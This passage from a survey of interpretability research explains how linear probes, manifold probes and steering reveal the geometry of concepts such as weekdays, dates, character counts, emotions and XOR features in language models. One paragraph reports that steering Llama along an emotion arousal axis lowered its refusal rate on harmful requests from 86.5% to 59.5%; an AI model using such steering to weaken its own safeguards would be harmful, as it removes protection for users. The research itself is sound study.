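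The evidence is weakest for weekdays. When the team copied results between weekday questions and plain sums, the numbers were off by four, as if Monday were 5 and not 1. In the experiment that set the circles directly, the best results came from counting Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. The 28 neurons clearly matter for weekday questions, but exactly how the model calculates the answers is less certain than for months.

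### How far this conflicts with the earlier interventions

Engels and colleagues called the circles the fundamental unit of computation in calendar arithmetic. If this means that the model finds the answer by rotating around the weekday or month circle, Feucht and colleagues' results are evidence against that claim in Llama 3.1 8B. But the original interventions can be interpreted in other ways.

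Engels and colleagues changed the starting day at its own token, before the model copies it to the last token. Feucht and colleagues found that interventions at the day's token stopped working around layers 15 to 17, just before the addition at layer 18. The circle therefore identifies the starting day before the addition. If an intervention changes that day to Friday, the model will answer Sunday whether it turns two steps around the circle or converts Friday to a number, adds two and converts the sum back.

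The experiment with points off the circle leaves the same question open, because Engels and colleagues recorded only which day had the highest logit at each point. Either a continuous angle or seven separate states would divide the plane into seven sectors, and confirming either one would not show how the model adds.

The circle of answers appears only after the addition. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find it at the last token until layers 22 to 25, although the answer was already present at layer 18. Their failure to find it earlier is weak evidence by itself, because their circular probes used only the top five principal components, and in Mistral a plot of the top components did not show the circle of answers either. The copying experiments are better evidence, because they show that 3 and 15 are still represented differently at layer 18. Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer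 28, where the answer is already in calendar form. Their experiment therefore concerns how finished answers are arranged, and they list interventions on intermediate steps as future work.

Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B, so Mistral may do the arithmetic differently. They tested only questions that count forwards, not ones such as "what month is four months before July?", and did not trace how the model turns 14 into February.

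## Dates, places and character counts: successful regression on a curved manifold

Weekdays and months have only a few values, but a date, a location or a count can have hundreds. Researchers usually probe for such quantities with linear regression. A regression can reach a high R² even when the activations lie on a bent curve or surface, so a high R² doesn't show that the model stores the quantity along a straight line. Such a curve or surface is called a representation manifold if position on it corresponds to the concept's value.

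### A map and a timeline from names

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Llama 2 models represent where places are and when events happened. They collected six datasets. Three contained places, and the other three contained historical figures with their year of death, creative works with their release date, and *New York Times* headlines with their publication date. They ran each place, figure, work and headline through the model and saved the activation of its last token at every layer. They fitted a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to predict the date or the latitude and longitude from these activations.

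The table shows results for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. The R² values are for held-out names at 60% of the model's depth. The error in the last two columns is the share of names whose predicted positions are closer to a given name's true position than that name's own predicted position is. A perfect score is 0, and random guessing would give 0.5.

| Names | Number | R², linear probe | R², small neural network | Error, random split | Error, whole block held out |
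|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The neural network did little better than the linear probe, and sometimes worse. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, "or at the very least are linearly decodable".

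They also considered how a probe could produce a map that the model doesn't have, much as the regression on the weekday simplex produced a "time direction" from its labels. If the model had one direction for each country and nothing else about location, a regression could weight each direction by that country's latitude. It would place every city at the centre of its country and still get a high R².

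Gurnee and Tegmark left whole blocks, such as one country or one century, out of the probe's training data and checked where the probe placed the names in the missing block. Errors for dates barely changed. Errors for world places more than doubled but stayed well below the 0.5 expected by chance. The probe usually placed a missing country in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself has coordinates. They add that directions for larger or smaller regions that don't follow national borders could produce the same result.

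They found further evidence in individual neurons. The value of one neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of creative works. When they fixed this value and asked the model to complete the year of a famous song, film or book, the predicted decade changed with that value. The model therefore uses information about dates, but the experiment doesn't show that the dates lie along a line.

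### A perfect score on a parabola

None of these tests can distinguish a straight line from a curve. Suppose a model stores a quantity z as the point (z, z²). For z = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the activations are (−2, 4), (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), which lie on a parabola. A regression with weights of 1 and 0 recovers z exactly, so its R² is 1 and no neural network can do better. It also passes the test with missing blocks, because if we fit it without the point for z = 0, it still predicts z correctly at that point.

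The probe ignores the second coordinate, which accounts for 58% of the variance among the five points (2.8, compared with 2 for the first). This matters for steering because the straight path from z = −2 to z = 2 passes through (0, 4), which no value of z produces. The probe outputs 0 there, but the model's activation for z = 0 is (0, 0).

The bend also makes more labels readable. A threshold on the second coordinate separates the two extreme values of z from the three in the middle, which no threshold on a straight line can do. A linear probe can read exactly the functions of the form a + bz + cz² from these activations, so the shape of the curve determines which functions of z are linearly readable.

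A linear regression can predict z well from points on a curve even if no linear function of those points equals z exactly. If the values are evenly spaced around half a circle, the best linear prediction of position along the arc has an R² of 0.986.

### How the Manifold Probe works

An ordinary regression probe predicts a target the researcher has chosen, such as the year. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) introduces the Manifold Probe, which also learns the target. It finds which functions of a concept are linearly readable and uses them to reconstruct the shape of the manifold.

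Modell assumes that an activation x is a sum of parts for different concepts. For a song with release date z, this gives

x = φ(z) + η,

where φ(z) is the date's position on the manifold and η is everything else the activation contains, such as information about the artist. Modell also assumes that η is statistically independent of the date. The method then has four steps.

1. Choose a function f(z) and a linear readout w·x + b together, so that the average of (f(z) − w·x − b)² is as small as possible. The function must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Without this condition, a function that is 0 for every date would give a perfect but useless fit.
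2. Repeat the search for a second function, a third and so on, requiring each new function to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
3. For each function, run a regression in the opposite direction, from f(z) to the activation. This gives a vector u, the direction in which activations move when the function's value changes.
4. Add the parts together to estimate the manifold: φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

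For any fixed readout direction w, the best choice of f at a given date is the average readout over all activations with that date. Since η is independent of the date, this average is w·φ(z), the manifold's position along w, plus a constant. The first step therefore recovers the shape, because each learned function gives the manifold's position along one direction and together the functions supply its coordinates.

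On the parabola, the method would find two functions, z/√2 and (z² − 2)/√2.8. The third step would assign them the vectors (√2, 0) and (0, √2.8). Multiplying each function by its vector and adding the results gives (z, z² − 2), which is the original curve shifted so that its mean is 0. On a straight line, the method would find only one readable function. On an evenly occupied circle, it would find a sine and a cosine, which a researcher using a circular probe has to specify in advance.

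The third step is necessary because a readout's direction can differ from the direction in which the model stores the information, as in the earlier example with "cat" and "happy".

Modell builds each function from splines, which are short polynomial pieces that join smoothly, and penalises sharp bends. The fitted manifold will therefore look smooth even if the activations form separate clusters. Release dates are spread over many years, so this is less of a concern for them than for weekdays, where the gaps between the seven points seem to be empty. The method also needs many more examples than the activation has dimensions, which can mean tens of thousands for a large model. For smaller datasets, Modell suggests reducing the activations to their principal components first.

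### Decades and states in Llama 2

Modell applied the method to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using two of Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets. After filtering, these contained 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States. Modell used half of each set for training and half for testing.

The learned functions are hard to interpret directly because any rotation of them describes the same manifold equally well. Modell took the top five functions for dates at layer 16 and rotated them so that each would be close to zero for most dates. The rotated functions approximately separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. Their R² values on the test set ranged from 0.34 to 0.44, so more than half of the variance in each was unexplained.

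These modest scores are still good evidence that the dates don't lie on a straight line. The five R² values add up to about 1.97. If the dates lay on a straight line and Modell's assumptions held, the R² values of any set of uncorrelated functions could add up to at most 1, because every readout would depend on the same single coordinate.

The assumption that the date is independent of everything else is doubtful, though. For example, hip-hop songs are much more common in the later decades. If the model has a direction for hip-hop, a probe could use it to read a function that is high for recent decades, even if that direction doesn't represent dates. Some of the apparent curvature could come from other properties that correlate with the release date.

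For places, three functions were considerably more predictable than the rest at every layer. A flat map has only two independent coordinates, so the third function suggests that the map bends. When Modell rotated the top 32 functions, many became concentrated on individual states. This raises Gurnee and Tegmark's question about countries again, because a model with a separate direction for each state would give the same result as a map that bends through many dimensions. Gurnee and Tegmark had conjectured an arrangement between these two, in which the model represents a place as a combination of nearby reference points at several scales.

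Modell also compared the learned functions with direct regression on the labels. For dates, the most readable function was almost identical to the year, and its R² closely followed that of direct regression at every layer, so Gurnee and Tegmark's choice of target was close to the best available. For places, the most readable function had a higher R² than either latitude or longitude, so neither is the model's most readable coordinate. (The paper's sentence on this result says "time", but it must mean space, because it compares the function with latitude and longitude, and the plot's caption assigns those two regressions to the US places.)

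To test whether the model uses the date manifold, Modell steered it with a three-dimensional version of the manifold. For 1,400 works, Modell added 100 × φ(z) to the activation at the end of the title, where z was a target year from 1950 to 2019. The probability that the model then gave a year within two years of the target peaked at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's true decade. It fell sharply after layer 15 and returned to its unsteered level by layer 20. Steering had little effect on whether the model answered with a year at all, except when the target was in the 1950s.

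Modell claims only some success at steering the model to particular years. The result shows the directions affect the model's answers, but it is weaker evidence about the shape of the manifold. The multiplier of 100 pushes the activation far beyond the estimated curve, so the model never receives an activation on the curve. The experiment also compares steered runs with unsteered runs, not with runs steered along a single straight direction for the year.

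### Counting characters in a line of text

The evidence for a curved representation is stronger for character counts, which the model has to compute for itself. Some texts, such as old emails and scanned articles, have a line break after a fixed number of characters. To predict the next break, a language model must track how many characters the current line contains, although its input tokens carry no information about their length.

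Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, does this, using ordinary prose wrapped to widths from 15 to 150 characters. A linear regression on the activations after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. Points spread evenly around half a circle would give about the same R², and Gurnee and colleagues state that their result doesn't show that the model represents the count along a single line.

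They had started with one-dimensional regression probes and made little progress. The first clue to the shape came from a dictionary of sparse features, similar to the autoencoder dictionaries that revealed the weekday circle. Ten features responded to the character count, each within its own range. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and the next from about 45 to 65. The ranges overlapped and widened at higher counts.

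The team then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among these averages. In the first three components, the averages formed a helix-like curve, and the other three showed a more complicated twist. The ten features sat at intervals along this curve, and combinations of neighbouring features closely reproduced the stretches between them.

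Gurnee and colleagues also described the curve with a softmax probe that had 150 classes, one for each count. Its typical error was 5 characters, about the same as a regression with an R² of 0.985 would have if the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150. Accuracy is therefore no reason to prefer either probe, but the 150 weight vectors contain information about the curve's shape that the regression's single vector doesn't. Six components also captured 82% of the variance in these weight vectors.

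Interventions showed that the model uses these six dimensions. Removing them made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break but had little effect otherwise. In another test, the team used a sentence that had reached 42 characters and whose next word, "aluminum", was too long to fit. Replacing the average activation for a count of 42 with the average for a different count, within the six dimensions alone, was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

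### Why a bent curve helps to tell nearby counts apart

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the curve. The first is that the model must distinguish 41 characters from 42, so neighbouring counts need to be far enough apart to stand out from noise. It can't get this spacing by making a straight line longer, because very large activations cause problems in a transformer, and normalisation removes much of the difference in length between activations.

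A simplified example shows how much bending can help. It compares three ways of arranging 150 counts while keeping every activation within 1 unit of the centre.

- On a straight line from −1 to 1, neighbouring counts are 0.013 apart.
- On a circle with a radius of 1, they are 0.042 apart.
- A third option combines three circles in separate planes. As the count goes from 1 to 150, the activation goes around the first circle once, the second twice and the third three times. With the circles scaled down so that the total distance from the centre is still 1, neighbouring counts are 0.090 apart, nearly seven times as far as on the line.

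The last arrangement uses six dimensions, like the curve in Claude. It simplifies that curve by using closed circles, which put a count of 150 next to a count of 1, while the real curve doesn't have to close. But Gurnee and colleagues found that waves of this kind explained at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components, which explain as much variance as that number of dimensions can.

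Packing the curve into a few dimensions creates a ripple in the similarity between counts. In the example with three circles, the cosine similarity between two counts is the average of three cosines, one for each circle. It is 1 for identical counts, −0.33 for counts 25 characters apart, 0 at 50 apart and −0.33 again at 75 apart. The 150 probes showed a similar ripple, with each probe's response strongest near its own count, then falling and partly recovering as the count moved away. A model could avoid the ripple by giving each count its own dimension, but this would take 150 dimensions.

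The second reason is that the curve lets the model compare the current count i with the line width k, which it must do to notice that a line is nearly full. A transformer's attention heads make such comparisons with dot products. If i and k were each represented by a single number, the dot product would be their product, which doesn't measure how close they are. A count of 42 in a 50-character line gives 2,100, and a count of 30 in a 75-character line gives 2,250, although the first line has 8 characters left and the second has 45.

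On a circle where one full turn represents T characters, a linear map can rotate the position of the character count i forward by a small offset ε. Its dot product with the position of the line width k is then cos(2π(i + ε − k)/T), which is largest when ε characters remain. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do this with the full curve. The rotation raised the maximum cosine similarity between the probe vectors for the count and the width from about 0.25 to nearly 1, with the peak where the count was slightly below the width. Several heads use different offsets, and their combined output gives the number of remaining characters more precisely than any single head's output.

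### The same count in a second model

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found a similar curve in Llama 3.1 8B. Their regression for character count peaked at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86. Three principal components captured 96.8% of the variance among the average activations. Two traced a circle that would take about 155 characters to complete, while the third rose almost steadily, so the curve was a single turn of a helix. Removing these three dimensions greatly increased the model's line-break errors, but removing three random ones had almost no effect.

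Claude's regression had the higher R², although its curve took up more dimensions. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and somewhat different data, but it illustrates that R² doesn't measure how straight a representation is.

Todd and colleagues also tested whether a more regular helix would improve the model. They fine-tuned the model to move its average activation for each count towards an ideal helix, without training it on correct line breaks. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct text reduced the error to 4.6. But when they copied just the three helix coordinates from either fine-tuned model into the original one, the error fell only to 12.9. Training on the helix had evidently changed other parts of the activation too, and most of the improvement depended on those changes.

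They directly compared straight and circular targets using month arithmetic. The original model answered only 36.3% of the questions correctly, because the set included durations of up to 95 months. Training it to place the starting month and the duration at even steps along straight lines raised accuracy to 60.5%. Training it instead to place them on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 raised accuracy to 73.3%.

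The circles use more dimensions than the lines, which could explain the difference. Todd and colleagues therefore ran a control in the same planes as the circles but used the model's own, less regular positions as the targets. The control reached 61.9%, so the regular circular shape seems to help apart from the extra dimensions.

### Many probes along one curve

The 150 probes for character counts are an example of what Yocum and colleagues (2025) called linear field probes. In these families of linear probes, each probe responds to one part of a concept's range, and together they cover a manifold. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues used such a family in *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) to study how Llama 3.2 represents a probability distribution. They gave the model long lists of random whole numbers from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, its predictions for the next number closely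 matched the distribution.

The team then trained a softmax probe to identify the distribution's mean from nine options between 300 and 700. Its accuracy was 87% at layer 0 and 99% at layer 15. Nine unrelated clusters could give the same accuracy, but the angles between the nine weight vectors provide more information about how the classes are arranged. In the idealised classifier from the first section, each class's weight vector is its mean. Measured from the centre of all the classes, these vectors point in just two opposite directions if the classes lie on a line, and every pair is separated by the same angle if the classes form a regular simplex. On a smooth curve, the vectors turn gradually from one class to the next.

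Sarfati and colleagues found that the weight vectors turned gradually as the mean changed. They could estimate the vector for a mean of 350 from those for 300 and 400 without training a new probe. They caution that the weight vectors show how to read the mean from the activations, not where the activations lie. Using principal components, they found that the activations also formed a smooth curve.

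They also steered the model from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 500, either in a straight line towards the average activation for 700 or along the curve. On the straight path, the model's predictions reached a mean of 500 but were spread much too widely. On the curved path, they stayed close to a normal distribution with the original standard deviation of 100. Like the path through (0, 4) in the parabola example, the straight path fails because it reaches the right mean at a point where the model's own activations don't lie.

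## Emotions: a positive-negative probe and a structure with more dimensions

Emotions, unlike dates or character counts, have no known values that researchers can check a probe against. Psychologists often rate them instead on two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, but anger is high in arousal and sadness is low. A probe that separates positive from negative emotions therefore tests only for valence.

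### A probe for good and bad events

Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, trained such a probe on models of several families and sizes. They mainly study how models represent safety, but used emotion for this comparison because some of the smaller models have no safety-trained version.

Their prompts describe everyday events in two sets, one positive (such as the reader's crush asking to spend time together) and one negative (such as someone who promised to meet not showing up). The probe used the last layer's activation at the last token of each prompt, and the team tested it on emotions that were not in its training data.

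Probe accuracy was clearly higher in models whose activations have more than 2,000 dimensions than in narrower models. In principal component plots of the last layer, the two sets similarly formed separate clusters in models with more than 3,000 dimensions and overlapped in smaller ones. Teo and colleagues concluded that abstract concepts need a large enough activation space to be represented linearly, meaning as a direction. They treat high probe accuracy as enough to show that a concept is represented this way.

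As the weekday shapes showed, a probe can cleanly separate two groups without establishing that the concept is represented as a direction. The test also used only two labels, so it could not show whether mildly pleasant events fall between neutral and very pleasant ones.

The role of width is also uncertain, because wider models are usually larger and better at understanding text. A small model may fail to infer that a missed meeting is disappointing. The overlap in the smaller models' plots is weak evidence. In the same paper's plots for Gemma 1.1 7B, harmful and harmless prompts overlapped in the first two components, but a flat plane separated them in the first three.

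### Why a valence probe cannot tell anger from sadness

Suppose a model stores valence as the first coordinate of an activation and arousal as the second, with four emotions at the corners of a square.

| Emotion | Activation | Score of valence probe | Score of arousal probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Calm | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| Anger | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| Sadness | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 |

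The valence probe has weights of 1 and 0 and a threshold at zero. It labels all four emotions correctly as positive or negative but gives anger and sadness the same score, so no further processing of its output can tell them apart. Their activations do differ, and a second probe with weights of 0 and 1 separates the two.

The result of steering along the valence direction also depends on the starting emotion. Adding (2, 0) turns anger into joy and sadness into calm.

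A test on held-out emotions can distinguish the geometry in this example from a simplex, where each emotion has its own independent axis. Suppose a researcher trains the probe on joy and anger alone, and it uses the direction from one cluster to the other. In the example, that direction is (2, 0), so the probe also classifies calm and sadness correctly. On a simplex, the probe would put weight only on the axes for joy and anger, so calm and sadness would both score 0 and the probe could not separate them.

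High accuracy on held-out emotions is therefore evidence that positive emotions share something that negative ones lack. Accuracy on new sentences about the training emotions would not show this. But the shared property could be that the sentences describe good events, whether or not the model represents anyone's feelings about them. The choice of training emotions also matters, because a probe trained on joy and sadness would use the direction (2, 2), which gives calm and anger the same score.

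### A plane found without valence or arousal ratings

Researchers have to examine many emotions at once to find structure beyond valence. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, each about a character experiencing it. They then ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards.

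The team computed each emotion's vector by subtracting the average over all emotions from the average for that emotion. To remove influences unrelated to emotion, they also took out the directions that accounted for half the variance in emotionally neutral transcripts.

They computed the principal components of the 171 vectors without using any ratings of valence or arousal. The first component ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and the second separated serene, reflective states from angry or playful ones. They then compared the components with human ratings for 45 emotions that also appeared in a study of those ratings.

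*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeats the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, a model without assistant training, using new stories again written by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance on the first component | 26% | 26.7% |
| Variance on the second component | 15% | 13.4% |
| Correlation with human valence ratings | 0.81 | 0.72 |
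| Correlation with human arousal ratings | 0.66 | 0.67 |

If the 171 vectors formed a regular simplex, each component would account for only 0.6% of the variance. The two leading components account for far too much to be explained by a simplex, and the ratings can't have produced them. But the result for arousal is less stable than the table suggests. In Gemma, it appeared only in late layers and with the full set of emotions, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. In Claude, arousal corresponded to a mixture of the second and third components, depending on the layer.

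Much of the structure comes from the words in the stories. When Hollowell used Gemma's token embeddings, the vectors the model has before any layer runs, the correlation with valence was already 0.48. The correlation with arousal was 0.18, so later layers contribute most of that axis. Sofroniew and colleagues had described the geometry as a "sanity check" on their vectors and suggested that a simple text-embedding model might find it too.

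The plane also leaves out more than half of the variance (59% in Claude). Adding arousal separates anger from sadness, but anger and fear are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so they land close together in the plane. Claude's vectors contain finer distinctions. When the team sorted them into ten clusters, anger grouped with hostility and frustration, while sadness grouped with grief and melancholy. Such groups are not firm, at least in Gemma, where about a third of the assignments changed when Hollowell reran the clustering from a different random start.

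Sofroniew and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on dialogues to test whether the model continuously tracks a character's emotion, even when the character hides it or talks about something else. The probe chose among 15 emotions, so chance accuracy was 6.7%. On held-out dialogues, its accuracy was 76% for hidden emotions and 39% for unexpressed emotions in conversations about neutral topics. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little recognisable emotional content. The team suspected that the probe had learned quirks of the training dialogues, and did not accept its accuracy as evidence that the model continuously stores a character's emotional state.

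### A circle fitted to ratings

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) report that emotions form a circle in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models. They used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. For each emotion, they averaged the activations at the last token of the comments with that label and subtracted the average for neutral comments.

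They then asked each model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal, from −1 to 1. They reduced the emotion vectors to their leading principal components, fitted a regression to predict each rating, and used the regression weights as the valence and arousal axes. In Llama, positions along these axes correlated with the ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. The first principal component alone reached 0.89 for valence, but no single component exceeded 0.54 for arousal.

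When the team projected the 27 vectors onto the two axes, the points appeared to form a circle. They fitted a circle and scored the fit by dividing the points' average distance from its centre by the standard deviation of that distance. Higher scores mean a tighter ring. Llama scored 4.08, Qwen3 8B scored 3.13 and Qwen3 14B scored 2.76. Points spread evenly over a filled disc would score 2.83, because their average distance from the centre is 0.667 of the radius and the standard deviation is 0.236 of the radius. The evidence for a ring is therefore moderate in Llama and very weak in the Qwen models.

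Even in Llama, the circle probably comes from the ratings. The regression predicts the ratings from the vectors, so projecting those vectors onto the fitted axes essentially gives back its predictions. If the fit is good, the projection must look like a plot of the ratings. Sun and colleagues point out that their method doesn't strictly guarantee a circle, since the ratings are of single words while the vectors come from comments, but the regression is still fitted to the same vectors that are then projected.

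Those ratings already form a ring. On the same measure, Llama's ratings of the 27 words score about 5.7, higher than its activations do. The middle of the ring is empty because Llama rated no emotion as neutral in valence (realisation and surprise came closest, at −0.30). Like the circular probe for weekdays, this regression has a shape built into its targets. Llama also rated none of the 27 emotions as both pleasant and low in arousal, so the corner that calm occupies in the example above is empty.

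A better test uses words that played no part in the fit. The team projected the activations for 44,728 English words onto the axes and compared the results with human ratings. The correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. They suggest that arousal depends more on context, which isolated words lack. The arousal axis also depended on whose ratings they used. When they fitted it to human ratings instead of the model's own, its cosine similarity with the original axis was above 0.65, so the two could be up to 49 degrees apart. For valence, the similarity was always above 0.90.

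### A V shape built from probe accuracies

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, also used GoEmotions but found a V shape instead of a circle. They asked Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B to classify the comments, kept the activations for correct answers, and averaged each over its tokens. They kept only emotions with at least 100 correct answers, which left 20 emotions for Gemma and 16 for Mistral.

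For each pair of emotions, the researchers trained a logistic regression probe and used its accuracy on held-out comments as the distance between them. They then used multidimensional scaling to turn these distances into coordinates. In two dimensions, the layout formed a V, with neutral comments at the point, positive emotions along one arm and negative emotions along the other. Llama 3 70B Instruct showed the same general layout.

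The team compared the layout with human ratings by rotating and scaling it to fit them as closely as possible. The match was significantly better than with shuffled emotion labels in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, 17 of Mistral's 32 and 34 of Llama's 80. The team used the ratings only after building the layout, so the ratings could not have created it. However, a good match on valence alone could make the overall result significant.

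Choi and Weber also found that the variance was spread over many dimensions. The participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions share the variance, was about 17 in Gemma. Twenty emotions can span at most 19 dimensions, and a regular simplex would have a ratio of 19.

This result is limited evidence about how the activations are arranged, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Once a probe can separate every pair almost perfectly, all the accuracy-based distances are nearly equal, whatever the real arrangement. Seven tight weekday clusters on a straight line would all be 100% separable in pairs, so they would appear as a simplex under this method. Gemma's average pairwise accuracy was above 90% at every layer. However, the match with human ratings doesn't depend on using accuracy as the distance, because it also appeared when the team used cosine distances between average activations.

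The circle and the V correspond to two models from psychology. The circle goes back to a 1980 paper by James Russell, and the V reflects a later observation that strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions tend to be more arousing than neutral ones. Choi and Weber included neutral comments as a point in the layout, while Sun and colleagues subtracted the average of the neutral comments and plotted only the other 27 categories.

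Modell argues that time has a natural order, but emotion counts as a continuous concept only once a researcher has chosen a mathematical model for it. His example has three dimensions: valence, arousal and dominance (the degree of control a person feels). The evidence for a closed circle depends on such a choice, but the evidence that valence is a leading axis doesn't, since it also comes from methods that used no ratings.

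### Steering single emotions and steering the axes

All three teams also tested whether their directions affect a model's behavior. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of 64 activities and converted its choices into scores like those used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector at the words describing an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with an emotion's vector correlated at 0.85 with how well that vector's activation had predicted the original preferences. The vectors clearly affect Claude's choices, but each contains everything that sets one emotion apart, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the plane.

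Choi and Weber steered Llama 3 70B with the direction of a probe for anger and joy, and reported that this shifted the valence of the model's sentences. Both emotions are high in arousal, so the experiment mainly tests valence.

Sun and colleagues steered along the axes themselves while Llama answered neutral prompts, and a separate model scored the text from 1 to 5. At full strength, the valence axis raised valence by 0.75 or lowered it by 0.73. The arousal axis raised arousal by 0.50 but lowered it by only 0.16. Steering towards pleasant text also raised arousal by 0.49, almost as much as the arousal axis did. The team attributes this to a known tendency in language for strongly positive or negative wording to seem more arousing.

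Their tests on harmful requests show that an emotion's position in the plane doesn't determine how steering with it affects refusals. Llama refused 86.5% of these requests without steering. Adding the arousal axis lowered this to 59.5%. Adding the vector for anger, fear, joy or excitement at the same strength raised it to between 92.5% and 97.5%, although Llama rates all four as highly arousing. Valence can't explain the difference, because two of these emotions are pleasant and two are unpleasant. One likely cause is that each vector includes whatever distinguishes emotional comments in general from neutral ones. The team subtracted this shared part before fitting the axes, so it can lie outside the plane.

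## Arbitrary logical combinations: probes that succeed on labels nobody expected the model to store

Representing dates and emotions is useful to a language model, but linear probes also succeed on labels with no obvious use, such as whether exactly one of two unrelated things is true of a sentence. This relation is called exclusive or (XOR). With 1 for true and 0 for false, a XOR b is 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they are the same.

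### How a third dimension makes XOR readable

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, a and b, each either 0 or 1. The four cases are the corners of a square. XOR groups (1, 0) with (0, 1), and (0, 0) with (1, 1). The lines joining the members of each pair cross at the centre of the square, so no straight line can separate the groups. If the four cases are equally common, a linear probe can reach at most 75% accuracy, for example by answering "a or b", which is wrong only when both are 1.

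Cover's count gives 14 separable dichotomies out of 16 for four points in a plane. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) identifies the two exceptions as XOR and its complement, which is true when a and b agree. Moving the points within the plane doesn't raise the count, because any arrangement that makes XOR separable makes some other dichotomy inseparable. In three dimensions, all 16 are separable.

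A third coordinate for "a and b", which equals the product ab, is enough because

a XOR b = a + b − 2ab.

| a | b | ab | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A probe with weights of 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of one half therefore classifies XOR perfectly. If the third coordinate is only 0.1 × ab, a weight of −20 gives the same result, provided the noise in that coordinate is small enough.

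The same idea applies to activations with thousands of dimensions. We can average the activations for each of the four combinations of *a* and *b*, and compare how the average shifts when *a* becomes true with *b* false and with *b* true. If the two shifts are identical, the four averages form a parallelogram and no linear probe can separate XOR. If the shifts differ in a direction outside the parallelogram's plane, the averages form a tetrahedron, and a probe can realise all 16 dichotomies of them. It can do the same for the individual activations if the clusters are tight enough. The averages can form a tetrahedron without the model storing XOR, because the model only has to represent *a* slightly differently when *b* is true.

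### Alice, Bob and the word "not"

In January 2024, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks published *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* The post grew out of a dispute with Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind over contrast-consistent search, a method for finding a truth probe without labels. The method runs a model on two versions of each question, one answered "true" and one answered "false", and searches for a probe that gives them opposite outputs. It first subtracts the average activation of each version so that the probe can't just detect which answer word is present.

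A Google DeepMind team had added the word "banana" or "shed" to the questions at random, and the method found a probe for that word instead of for truth. A probe for "banana" alone would give the same output for both versions of a question, so the probe had to detect "banana" XOR "true", which flips between them. Marks doubted that a model would represent this XOR linearly. Shah replied that if a model has separate directions for a, b and a XOR b, its later layers can compute any logical function of a and b linearly, so XORs might be useful by default. He claimed this only for the case his team had studied, but guessed that the pattern was common.

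Marks tested the idea on Llama 2 13B with about 1,500 statements of city locations, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and about 1,500 statements negated with "not". He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He trained linear probes on the layer 14 activation of the final full stop for 80% of the data and tested them on the other 20%.

Separate probes could detect whether a statement began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. Probes for the XORs of these features were also perfect or nearly perfect on the test data. "Alice" XOR "not" is the most surprising, because it has no obvious use. Marks got similar results when he moved the names to the end, and when he used random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

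He also split the statements into those with "not" and those without, and subtracted each group's average from the statements in it. A probe could then no longer detect "not", but it could still detect "Alice" XOR "not". "Alice" XOR "not" is true for half of the statements in each group, so subtracting the group averages leaves that direction intact.

The test statements contain no new combinations of "Alice" and "not", so the XOR probe only has to assign one label to each cluster in its training data, like the probe for Monday, Wednesday and Friday on a simplex.

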